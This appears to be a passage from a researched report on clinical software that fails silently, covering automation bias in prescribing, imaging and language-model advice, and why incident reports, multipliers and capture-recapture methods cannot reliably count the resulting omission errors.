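VA graded 95 of the events "minor", meaning they caused no injury and did not lead to a longer hospital stay or a higher level of care, so many researchers would not count them as harm. The case for counting the other 54 is stronger. The inspector general did not independently check VA's data.

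VA's deputy secretary disputed much of the report. He attributed most unfilled orders to human error, such as data entry mistakes, and objected to counting the radiology orders (77% of the total) as unfilled. Radiology staff with the right access could find those orders elsewhere in the software. The inspector general replied that staff still had to deal with each one, and that the software had allowed doctors to choose locations that could not work. The inspector general has the better argument on the second point, because doctors cannot be expected to know which locations on an official list will not work. Excluding the radiology orders would still leave 2,512 lost orders.

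VA could count the harm because the queue listed the lost orders, so reviewers could find the patient for each one and see what happened next. When a reminder fails to appear, there is no such list of the patients it should have appeared for.

### Models that learn from data

In all these cases, investigators could say when the software should have acted. The thyroid reminder, for example, had a written rule whose conditions a patient either met or did not. Wright and colleagues define a malfunction as decision support that does not work "as designed or expected", and a written rule makes the design easy to check. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* instead defines a malfunction as an undesired output from an alert, which, taken literally, excludes an alert that gives no output.

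A model that learns from data may have no rule of this kind. Suppose a hospital uses one to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a risk score, and the software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. If 50 patients develop sepsis and the software flags 40 of them, it gives no alert for the other 10, even though it is working as designed. The hospital chose the threshold knowing that it would miss some patients, since a lower one would have produced more false alarms.

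Such a model can also break, and the signs may be subtler than with a rule. If a laboratory changes the code for a blood test, a rule that depends on that test may stop firing. A model that combines dozens of measurements might keep producing scores without the missing one, but they would be less accurate. The software could then flag the wrong patients while the number of alerts stayed much the same, and a control chart like the one used in Portland would show nothing unusual.

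### What language models leave out

A language model usually answers a doctor's question, so it fails silently by leaving something out of the answer. It may recommend three sensible steps and omit a fourth that the patient urgently needs. To measure such omissions, someone has to decide beforehand what a complete answer would contain.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured models' errors of omission and commission in 100 cases based on questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A model made an error of omission if it did not recommend an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommended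 one rated 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had given the action the most extreme rating.

The researchers tested 20 prominent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. In the revised version of the study, which includes tests from 2026, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools did best. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no action, but its advice could still have led to severe harm about two-thirds as often.

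An incomplete answer leads to an omission error only if the clinician also misses what was left out. Wu and colleagues see this as a particular danger because "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". The doctor in the amiodarone case at least had a blank space where a reminder might have appeared, but a doctor reading a fluent, mostly correct plan may have even less to prompt a second look.

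There are good reasons to be cautious about the 80%. Wu and colleagues graded the answers with another language model, which they describe as very strict. It often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it but did not state it. Its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so the grading does not seem to have been careless, but strict grading inflates omissions more than commissions. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors might reasonably regard as their own job. Every case came from a doctor who needed a specialist's advice, so there was nearly always something worth recommending, and the share of omissions could be quite different in routine care.

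The finding that most severe errors are omissions probably still holds for this kind of question. Nearly every model was better at avoiding bad recommendations than at including all the important good ones.

A model's omissions may also be less regular than those of a broken rule. The researchers rewrote each case in ten ways that changed details but not the correct advice, and every model did worse on the rewritten cases. The broken thyroid reminder failed in the same way for every patient with the new drug code, so one test patient was enough to expose it. If a model includes a blood test for one description of a patient but leaves it out for another, one correct answer is weak evidence that it will include the blood test in other cases.

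*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to measure omissions in medical answers, suggests that omissions can depend heavily on the subject. It scores the harm from what a model leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while the version of Claude Opus tested scored 0 and three other models scored 0.2. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios from another group. A hospital that tested it only on those would have had no warning of the harmful omissions. Most of the benchmark's scores come from a single answer per scenario, so small differences between models mean little.

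Tools that draft notes from a recorded conversation raise a similar problem, but their notes can be checked against the recording. If a patient mentions chest pain and the draft leaves it out, a reviewer with the recording can confirm the omission without judging what good care would have been. The doctor who signs the note has only her memory of the visit to check it against, unless she listens to the recording.

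It also matters whether the software or the clinician left something out. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians wrote plans for some of the cases, with and without AI. Those with AI did better on average, but they often left out good recommendations the model had given them. The researchers knew this because they had transcripts of what the model told each physician. Without transcripts, a hospital could not tell whether the model failed to suggest a test or the doctor decided against it.

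## How many problems do clinicians miss when software stays silent?

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the 120 medical students missed 49% of dangerous prescriptions when they had no software to check for errors, and 78% when they had software that failed to flag the danger. The researchers could count even the misses that no participant noticed, because they had planted the errors and decided which ones the software would flag. On a ward, nobody has a complete list of the problems a doctor should have found that day.

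### The prescribing experiment

Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients, each with a short history and a list of three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine planted errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

Each student had three cases with no decision support, three in which the software flagged only the dangerous medicine, and three in which it failed to flag that medicine and falsely flagged a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time.

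| Decision support | Cases | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 159 (49.1%) | 24 (7.4%) |
| Correct | 338 | 28 (8.3%) | 18 (5.3%) |
| Incorrect | 356 | 277 (77.8%) | 229 (64.3%) |

All 28 omission errors with correct support came from students who overrode a correct alert, so the narrower definition would exclude them.

Each row would contain 360 cases, but the researchers planned an interruption in a third of them and left out those in which it never appeared. The interruption appeared only while a student was viewing drug information, so its frequency roughly shows how often students looked things up. It appeared in 116 of 120 cases with faulty software, but in only 84 of 120 with no software. Students with faulty software were evidently willing to check, but many probably looked up the medicine in the false alert rather than the dangerous one.

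Neither interruptions nor longer lists of medicines made a significant difference to omission errors. The finding about longer lists means little, because the long cases may not have been much harder. Students without software missed about as many errors on short lists (45.8%) as on long ones (48.3%).

### How many of the misses did the software cause?

Students missed 77.8% of the planted errors with faulty software and 49.1% with none, so the excess omission rate was 28.7 percentage points. The same subtraction for commission errors, 64.3 minus 7.4, gives 56.9 points. Dividing each excess by the total error rate with faulty software gives the share of errors attributable to it:

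- omission errors: 28.7 ÷ 77.8 = about 37%;
- commission errors: 56.9 ÷ 64.3 = about 88%.

In 100 cases with faulty software, students would miss about 78 dangerous prescriptions. They would have missed 49 with no software, so the faulty software accounts for the other 29, and nobody can tell which ones those are. But when a student left out a safe medicine after a false alert, the alert was almost certainly the reason, because students rarely left out those medicines otherwise.

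This calculation assumes that faulty software never helps anyone catch a problem they would otherwise have missed, which may not be quite true. A false alert could send a student to the drug reference, where they happen to read about the real danger. If the software helped some students this way, it must have misled more than 29 others to produce the same total.

In the most extreme case, all 51 students who would have caught the error on their own miss it, and 22 who would have missed it catch it. There are still 78 misses, but the software causes 51 of them, or 65%. The share of omission errors caused by the software is therefore between 37% and 65%, ignoring chance variation. The true figure is probably nearer 37%, because 65% requires the software to mislead every student who would otherwise have caught the error. For commission errors, the range is 88% to 100%.

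A more serious difficulty is that every missing alert came with a false alert in the same case, so the software was never completely silent. Students with decision support saw exactly one planned alert per case, whether it was right or wrong, and may have come to expect one error per patient. After dealing with the false alert, they had a reason to stop looking. The experiment can't show how many errors they would have missed if no alert had appeared.

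Other features of the study probably made the students more careful than usual. The researchers warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to double-check. The software was also faulty in half the cases where it was present, so an attentive student could learn not to trust it.

The participants were also beginners. Their average age was 24, more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and just seven had any training in electronic prescribing. Without software, they missed nearly half of the planted errors, but experienced prescribers might miss far fewer.

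### Cancers that imaging software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 mammograms where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

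The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain much of a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people made automation bias errors after looking at all the information they needed, and some of the mammogram readers may have done the same.

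Every reader worked without AI first, which is a weakness of the study. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. If readers had for some reason become more reluctant to call women back in the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The fall in sensitivity is large enough to take seriously, but the design can't establish that the AI caused all of it.

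In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half of them with lung cancer. The radiologists read the X-rays once without AI and three times with invented results that they believed came from a real AI. For four of the cancer cases, the invented result was "normal". When reading those four X-rays, radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time without AI, and 20.7% to 33.0% of the time in the three AI sessions.

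Those percentages rest on very little data. The analysis included only five radiologists, after a sixth saw through the cover story, so each session contributed about 20 readings of the four X-rays. The unaided rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. The AI also displayed the word "normal" on the image instead of staying silent, and the experimenter read it aloud. A clinician may find that more reassuring than a screen with no alert.

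The idea that imaging software can cause misses is much older than current AI. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2004 mammography experiment by Alberdi, which compared readers who had an early detection aid with a separate group without it. When the aid missed a cancer, readers who had it answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

The table compares these results with the prescribing experiment. The last column uses the same assumption as before, that a faulty aid never helps.

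| Task | Missed without software | Missed when software failed to flag it | Excess omission rate | Share of misses attributable to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing (Lyell and colleagues) | 49% | 78% | 29 points | 37% |
| Mammograms (Taib and colleagues) | 29% | 61% | 32 points | 52% |
| Chest X-rays (Bernstein and colleagues) | 3% | 21% to 33% | 18 to 30 points | 87% to 92% |
| Mammograms, early detection aid (Alberdi) | 54% | 79% | 25 points | 32% |

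The excess omission rates are fairly similar, given how different the tasks were, but with so few studies this may be a coincidence. The attributable shares differ far more, mainly because they depend on how many problems people miss without help. The chest radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers without AI, so nearly all their later misses are attributed to it. The same is true of Skitka's students with the gauges and map, who also missed very little without their aid.

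The 37% from the prescribing experiment therefore applies to people who find the task hard. Skilled prescribers may miss fewer errors in total, but software may account for a larger share of the errors they miss.

### Where the studies disagree

The experiments agree less about false alerts than about missing alerts. In the prescribing experiment, false alerts caused many errors. Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect when the AI wrongly labeled X-rays abnormal, with unnecessary follow-up recommendations rising from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. But Taib and colleagues found that readers raised fewer false alarms when the AI had wrongly marked something.

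The way the AI displayed its findings may explain some of the difference. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked without AI. Only two did so with AI, although it had placed three prompts on the images. The highest suspicion score was 35 out of 100, which the readers may well have taken to mean that little was wrong. The medical students saw a warning with no score.

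Experience may also matter. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI findings affect people reading brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable with or without it. But the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study missed many more cancers when the AI missed them. Experience may protect people better against a false finding, which they can inspect and reject, than against a missing one.

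An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, is less reassuring about experience. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggested category was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These drops compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each drop is the loss of useful help.

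Some researchers have found very little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. But unlike a doctor who receives no reminder, a pathologist has to diagnose every sample and so has a reason to examine it whatever the AI shows.

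People also don't necessarily trust software more than colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared what second readers did after an AI or a human had read a mammogram first. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly if the AI had made that reading. However, the AI matched human readers at finding cancers and raised more false alarms, so the second readers may have been good mainly at rejecting false alarms. That would be weak evidence of how well they catch cancers the AI misses. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0% when a human did.

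### Language models

Experiments with language models have mostly tested wrong answers, which lead to errors of commission. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions on their own, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise theirs. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

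When the model was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time. Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 where they thought no source did.

This design cannot measure omission errors well, because the researchers had every physician look for the answer before seeing the model's.

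*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial from Pakistan in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that the 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, and that those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received error-free advice. Both groups had access to the model, so the trial doesn't show how many of their mistakes the physicians would have made without it.

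The closest thing to a comparison between omissions by language models and by unaided clinicians comes from emergency departments. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 notes drafted by a language model, six of which had something missing. Six physicians had each written notes by hand for those same six patients, and they left out the same item in 21 of the 36 notes (58%).

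If every physician who used an incomplete draft failed to add the missing item, the omission rate would be 100%, compared with 58% by hand, so the draft would account for at most 42% of the omissions. The researchers suggest that the missing items were neither prominent nor critical to safety. The audit covers only six cases, but it illustrates why a language model's omissions alone are a poor measure of the errors it causes.

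Physicians sometimes notice what a language model leaves out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave feedback on AI summaries of patient records reported missing information more often than invented information. Their feedback can't show how much missing information they overlooked.

### Why the rates cannot be carried over to wards

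The 78% miss rate applies only to problems that the software fails to flag, not to all problems. In the prescribing experiment, students whose software worked missed only 8.3% of errors. If the software failed to flag one error in ten and students behaved as they did in the experiment, they would miss about 15% of all errors, far fewer than the 49% they missed with no software. About half of those misses would be errors that the software had not flagged.

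Readers of capsule endoscopy, in which patients swallow a tiny camera that films the bowel, showed much the same pattern. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* reports that they missed 18 of 1,550 lesions with AI and 211 without it. But with AI they recorded no lesions that the software had not flagged, so they seem to have depended on it completely.

Results from real screening programmes can therefore look good even if automation bias is common. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, with no increase in false alarms. These figures cover all cancers, so better detection of the cancers the AI flagged could hide worse detection of those it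 missed.

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, presents Taib and colleagues' findings as the opposite of a study from the same month in which AI improved general radiologists' cancer detection. He argues that differences between readers reconcile the two. A simpler explanation is that Taib and colleagues' 39% covers only cancers the AI missed, while overall detection also includes those it found. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI detected cancer more accurately while spending less time looking at the rest of the breast. This narrower attention could help when the AI marks the right place but do harm when it doesn't.

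Problems are also much more common in experiments than in practice. Every prescribing case contained an error, and 40 of Taib and colleagues' 60 mammograms showed cancer. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have the disease, and warns that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes rarer. Clinicians may therefore miss a larger share of problems in practice than in these experiments, both with software and without it. It is hard to predict whether the gap between their miss rates with and without software would grow or shrink.

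Software in the experiments also fails unusually often. The AI in Taib and colleagues' study was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms, and the prescribing software was wrong in half the cases where it was present. Clinicians have much less reason to check hospital software that has worked for years. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on evaluating clinical AI, argues that the more clinicians trust a system, the more they treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. It says research has almost entirely overlooked this problem. If the argument is right, the excess omission rate could be higher on a ward than in a laboratory.

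Other differences suggest a lower rate in practice than in the experiment. A pharmacist or nurse may catch a dangerous prescription that a doctor has missed, whereas in the experiment the student's decision was final. Doctors on a ward also know that a mistake could hurt someone, and they may know their patients well. But they are tired and short of time in ways that experiments seldom reproduce. Together, these differences could easily make the rate higher or lower, and their effect will vary between hospitals.

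The tasks in these experiments also differ from the amiodarone case. Students who missed a dangerous medicine could see its name on the screen and had to decide whether to prescribe it, and radiologists could see the whole image. In the amiodarone case, nothing on the screen prompted the doctor to consider a thyroid test, and none of the experiments tested a missing reminder of that kind.

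## What can incident reports say about how common automation bias is?

Incident reports come from real wards, but like experiments, they cannot show by themselves how common automation bias is there. A hospital could search its reports for cases in which the software missed a problem or gave wrong advice, and count the omission and commission errors. But each total would depend on both how often clinicians make that kind of error and how readily staff report it, and the reports cannot separate the two.

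### Errors, reports and the chance of a report

On average, the number of reports about a kind of error equals the number of errors multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to a report. Dividing this equation for omission errors by the same equation for commission errors gives:

omission reports ÷ commission reports = (omission errors ÷ commission errors) × (chance of a report for an omission error ÷ chance of a report for a commission error)

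The hospital can count the reports on the left. To work out how the errors divide between the two kinds, it also needs the ratio of their chances of being reported, which it doesn't know.

Suppose clinicians at a hospital make 9,000 omission errors and 1,000 commission errors in a year. If 0.2% of the omission errors and 4% of the commission errors are reported, the hospital receives 18 reports of omission errors and 40 of commission errors. Omission errors make up 90% of the errors but only 31% of the reports, so someone judging by the reports alone would conclude that commission errors were more common.

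Two smaller differences can combine to produce a twentyfold difference in reporting. Suppose staff notice 10% of omission errors and 50% of commission errors. They connect 20% of the omwissions they notice with the software, and 80% of the commissions. They then report one in ten of the errors of either kind that they have connected with the software. Staff would report 0.2% of all omission errors and 4% of all commission errors, even though they are equally willing to report both kinds once they recognize the software's role. HHS OIG's 2012 study found a gap about as large in the reporting of falls and catheter-related events.

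The same 18 and 40 reports fit very different hospitals.

| Chance of a report: omission error | Chance of a report: commission error | Omission errors | Commission errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4% | 36,000 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 4% | 1,800 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 2% | 2% | 900 | 2,000 | 31% |
| 4% | 1% | 450 | 4,000 | 10% |

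The bottom row is unlikely, given how hard it is to notice a problem that software failed to flag. But the 58 reports provide no basis for choosing among the top three rows, where the number of omission errors varies twentyfold.

With only 58 reports, chance alone could put the omission share of reports anywhere from about 21% to 44%. Pooling reports from many hospitals would narrow that range, but the share of all errors that are omissions would remain as uncertain as before.

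Even if we knew the total number of errors, we could not work out from the reports how many were omissions. If clinicians had made 10,000 errors, for example, the reports would show only that at least 18 were omissions and at least 40 were commissions. The number of omissions could be anything from 18 to 9,960.

### The same problem with drug side effects

Researchers who use voluntary reports to drug regulators have to be careful when judging how common side effects are. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* used the US regulator's side-effect database to study antidepressants in young people. The database has no reliable count of how many people took each drug, so the researchers could not calculate how often side effects occurred. They add that people may report striking events, such as suicidal behaviour, more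 readily than inconspicuous ones.

Cancer drugs closely parallel the amiodarone case. *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS* looked for reports of tumours that grew during treatment. Doctors often attribute this growth to the natural course of the disease or to failed treatment, so they may be less likely to report it as a possible drug reaction.

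Some comparisons can still be valid despite under-reporting, however. Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, studied the reporting odds ratio, which compares how prominent a side effect is in reports about one drug and in reports about others. They found that only some kinds of under-reporting bias this ratio.

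Suppose the invented hospital buys a new prescribing system, and in the next year it receives 36 reports of omission errors and 40 of commission errors. The ratio of omission to commission reports has doubled, from 0.45 to 0.9. If an omission error is still one-twentieth as likely as a commission error to lead to a report, the ratio of the errors themselves has also doubled, from 9 to 18. The hospital can infer this doubling without knowing the one-twentieth figure, as long as the figure stays the same, because it cancels out when the two years are compared.

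The share of omission errors that staff report may change when a hospital adopts a new system. A new system usually comes with training, and if the trainers warned staff to watch for missing alerts, reports of omission errors would rise for that reason alone. Comparing reports from the two systems is still worthwhile, since a hospital may have some idea whether anything has changed how its staff report. The comparison can suggest that one system produces relatively more omission errors than the other, but it cannot show how many either produces.

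### Which omission errors are automation bias?

Even if a hospital received a full and honest report of every omission error, it still would not know how many of those errors were due to automation bias.

In a hypothetical incident report, a doctor describes prescribing an antibiotic to a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect some antibiotics strengthen. The software should have warned her but did not. She writes, "There was no alert, so I assumed the combination was safe." Her report shows that the software failed and suggests that she was relying on the alert. But if she had never learned about this interaction, she might have missed it even in a clinic with no alerts.

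Interviewing the doctor would help only a little. By the time she writes the report she knows what went wrong, and "the alert didn't appear" is easier to tell a manager than "I didn't know". She may also sincerely believe that she would have checked. Another doctor might write "I forgot to check" when he had stopped checking months ago because the software usually did it for him. An analyst who sorted these reports by their wording could easily count the first as automation bias when it wasn't, and miss it in the second.

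In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the faulty software accounted for about 37% of the omission errors and 88% of the commission errors. These shares describe a group, so they cannot show which individual reports involve automation bias.

Reports of commission errors are better evidence of automation bias than reports of omission errors, because doctors seldom withhold a safe and useful medicine unless a false alert prompts them to. Incident reports favour commission errors because staff are probably more likely to report them and analysts can attribute them to the software with more confidence.

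If the shares from the prescribing experiment applied to the invented hospital, automation bias would account for about 3,330 omission errors (79% of the total) and 880 commission errors. Applying the same shares to the hospital's reports would give about 7 omissions (only 16%) and 35 commissions.

Even this calculation assumes that reported errors resemble unreported ones, which is doubtful for omission errors. A doctor who knows a drug interaction well is more likely to realise later that an alert should have appeared. She is also more likely to have caught the danger unaided if she had been looking for it. Automation bias may therefore account for a larger share of reported omission errors than of unreported ones, in which case its share of all omission errors would be too low for the reported ones.

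### Multiplying by a fixed number

If staff report only a small fraction of errors, a hospital might try to correct for this by scaling its reports up. *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, cites direct observers who found 0.95 medication errors per patient per day, while voluntary reports contained as few as 0.02. Using the ratio of these two figures, the hospital would multiply its reports by almost 50.

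In the invented hospital, 58 of the 10,000 errors led to reports, so the correct overall multiplier is about 172. Applying it to each kind of error gives roughly 3,100 omission errors and 6,900 commission errors. The total is right, but the estimate for omissions is about a third of the true number and the estimate for commissions is almost seven times the true number, because a single multiplier preserves the reports' bias toward commission errors.

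The hospital could use a separate multiplier for each kind of error if it knew how likely each kind was to be reported. To learn that for omission errors, it would have to count them by a method that did not depend on reports. It would then hardly need the reports to estimate how common omission errors are.

A multiplier from one unit may not apply to another either. *Beyond Human Error* cites published intensive care error rates ranging from 6.8 to 4,995 per 1,000 patient-days, and attributes the range to differences in method rather than quality of care.

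Researchers can estimate unreported harm more reliably by measuring a rate directly. *Trust but verify* did this for a male circumcision programme in Zimbabwe. The researchers did their own prospective reviews at six sites, found higher rates of adverse events than the programme had recorded, and applied those rates to 95% of the circumcisions performed there over the previous three years. They estimated that the sites could have missed 3,431 adverse events (95% confidence interval 1,483 to 8,070). The estimate was 3,032 when they used one average rate for all the sites.

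That approach works only if the review period is typical of the previous three years, which is a fairly modest assumption when staff have performed the same procedure throughout. There was also a clear number of procedures to multiply by. To estimate omission errors the same way, a hospital would need to know how often the software failed to flag a problem and how often clinicians then missed it too.

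### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a more sophisticated correction. Biologists developed it to count animals: they catch some, tag them, release them, and see how many tagged ones turn up in the next catch. A hospital could use incident reports as one catch and tickets from the IT help desk as the other. The simplest version of the method estimates the total as

total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

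If the help desk has tickets for a third of the reported incidents, the method assumes it has tickets for a third of all incidents, including unreported ones.

We can roughly check this formula against the Swiss physician survey, which also covered incidents that physicians had not formally reported. Of the 398 physicians who had an incident, about 128 had used an incident reporting system and about 102 had told IT or the vendor. The published percentages imply that about 30 had done both. The formula gives 128 × 102 ÷ 30, or about 435, which is close to the actual 398.

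The method worked well there, but it estimated the number of physicians who had noticed an incident, because the survey left out those who had not.

Capture-recapture also underestimates the total when some events are more likely than others to appear on both lists. In another invented hospital, 1,000 of the 10,000 errors are conspicuous, and each list contains 20% of them. The other 9,000 are hard to notice, and each list contains only 0.2% of them. Each list then has 218 errors, of which about 40 appear on both, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula gives 218 × 218 ÷ 40, or about 1,190 errors, which is close to the number of conspicuous errors but far below the true total of 10,000.

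In the example, the estimate is too low because some errors are much easier to find than others, even though appearing on one list does not make a conspicuous error any more or less likely to appear on the other.

Lists can also influence each other directly. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how this could happen with deaths at work in Norway. If the police and the labour inspectorate know about a death, the physician who examines the body may well hear that it happened at work and record it that way. The registers then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. The same would happen in a hospital if the help desk passed serious tickets to safety staff, who then filed incident reports. If doctors instead felt that calling the help desk was enough and did not file a report, the lists would overlap less than they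 would by chance, and the estimate would be too high.

Missed matches also push the estimate up. If analysts in the invented hospital recognised only 20 of the 40 shared errors as the same event, the estimate would double to about 2,380. Some records may not be available to match. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch study, compared adverse events in patient records with incident reports, complaints and legal claims. It could not include cases that doctors had raised at meetings about deaths and complications, because some hospitals recorded these only on notepads.

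A third list can help researchers check whether two lists depend on each other, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. But if all three contain only errors that somebody noticed, the third list doesn't help researchers estimate how many errors went unnoticed.

### How well can better models do?

Some statistical methods allow for such differences and can perform reasonably well. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) tested five of them on simulated outbreaks. They created 500 datasets of 5,000 cases each, in which three simulated surveillance systems detected some of the cases under eight sets of conditions. No method was unbiased in all eight. Under the most complex conditions,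 methods that allowed detection by one system to affect the chance of detection by another came within 20% to 30% of the true total.

An estimate that close would be very useful to a hospital. Braeye and colleagues encourage epidemiologists to use the method, although they acknowledge that earlier reviews called it an "act of faith". *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, used it successfully in practice and estimated that the study's own cohort contained 75% of the cases and the voluntary reports only 6.1%.

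Both applications are easier than counting omission errors. When Braeye and colleagues made detection depend on age, a 100-year-old was nearly six times as likely to be detected as a 50-year-old. The difference was much larger in the hypothetical hospital, where a conspicuous error was 100 times as likely as an inconspicuous one to appear on each of the two lists. Kidney injury also shows up in a blood test, so researchers can find cases that no doctor had linked to a drug.

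Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* that when many events have almost no chance of appearing on any list, the possible error in the estimated total can be unlimited, because very different assumptions about the hard-to-find cases fit the observed ones equally well. They propose instead estimating only the number of cases whose chance of appearing on at least one list exceeds a set threshold. For a hospital, this would be roughly the number of software errors that somebody had a realistic chance of noticing, which would leave out many of the omission errors that matter here.

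*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that any capture-recapture estimate needs an assumption about how the cases on no list relate to the listed ones, and that the data cannot test this assumption. Two models can fit the lists identically and give arbitrarily different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise researchers to publish no estimate if they cannot justify an assumption from what they know about the subject. That advice seems right for omission errors, because there are several reasons to think that unnoticed errors differ from noticed ones.

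### Checking only the patients that software flagged

Researchers who study diagnostic tests face a similar problem. Doctors usually confirm a positive scan with a biopsy but seldom biopsy patients whose scans look normal, so they find most of the test's false alarms and few of the diseases it missed. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this partial verification bias. Hospital staff treat software in much the same way, because only an alert gives them something to check.

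Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The scan therefore detects 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

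Begg and Greenes devised a correction that estimates what the missing biopsies would have found.

1. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have it.

2. One-eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans probably have it.

3. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

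Doctors found 5 cancers that the scan had missed, but they had checked only a tenth of the patients in whom it could have missed one, so the scan missed far more than that.

A hospital cannot apply this correction to incident reports because it would need to know how many patients staff had checked when no alert appeared, including those who turned out to be fine. That number is 40 in the example. Nobody files an incident report to record that no alert appeared and nothing was wrong, so the reports contain the 5 but not the 40.

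The correction also assumes that the decision to take a biopsy depended only on the scan result. De Groot and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test this assumption with the available data. The equivalent assumption for clinical software would almost certainly be false, because staff are most likely to investigate a missing alert when the patient has already become ill.

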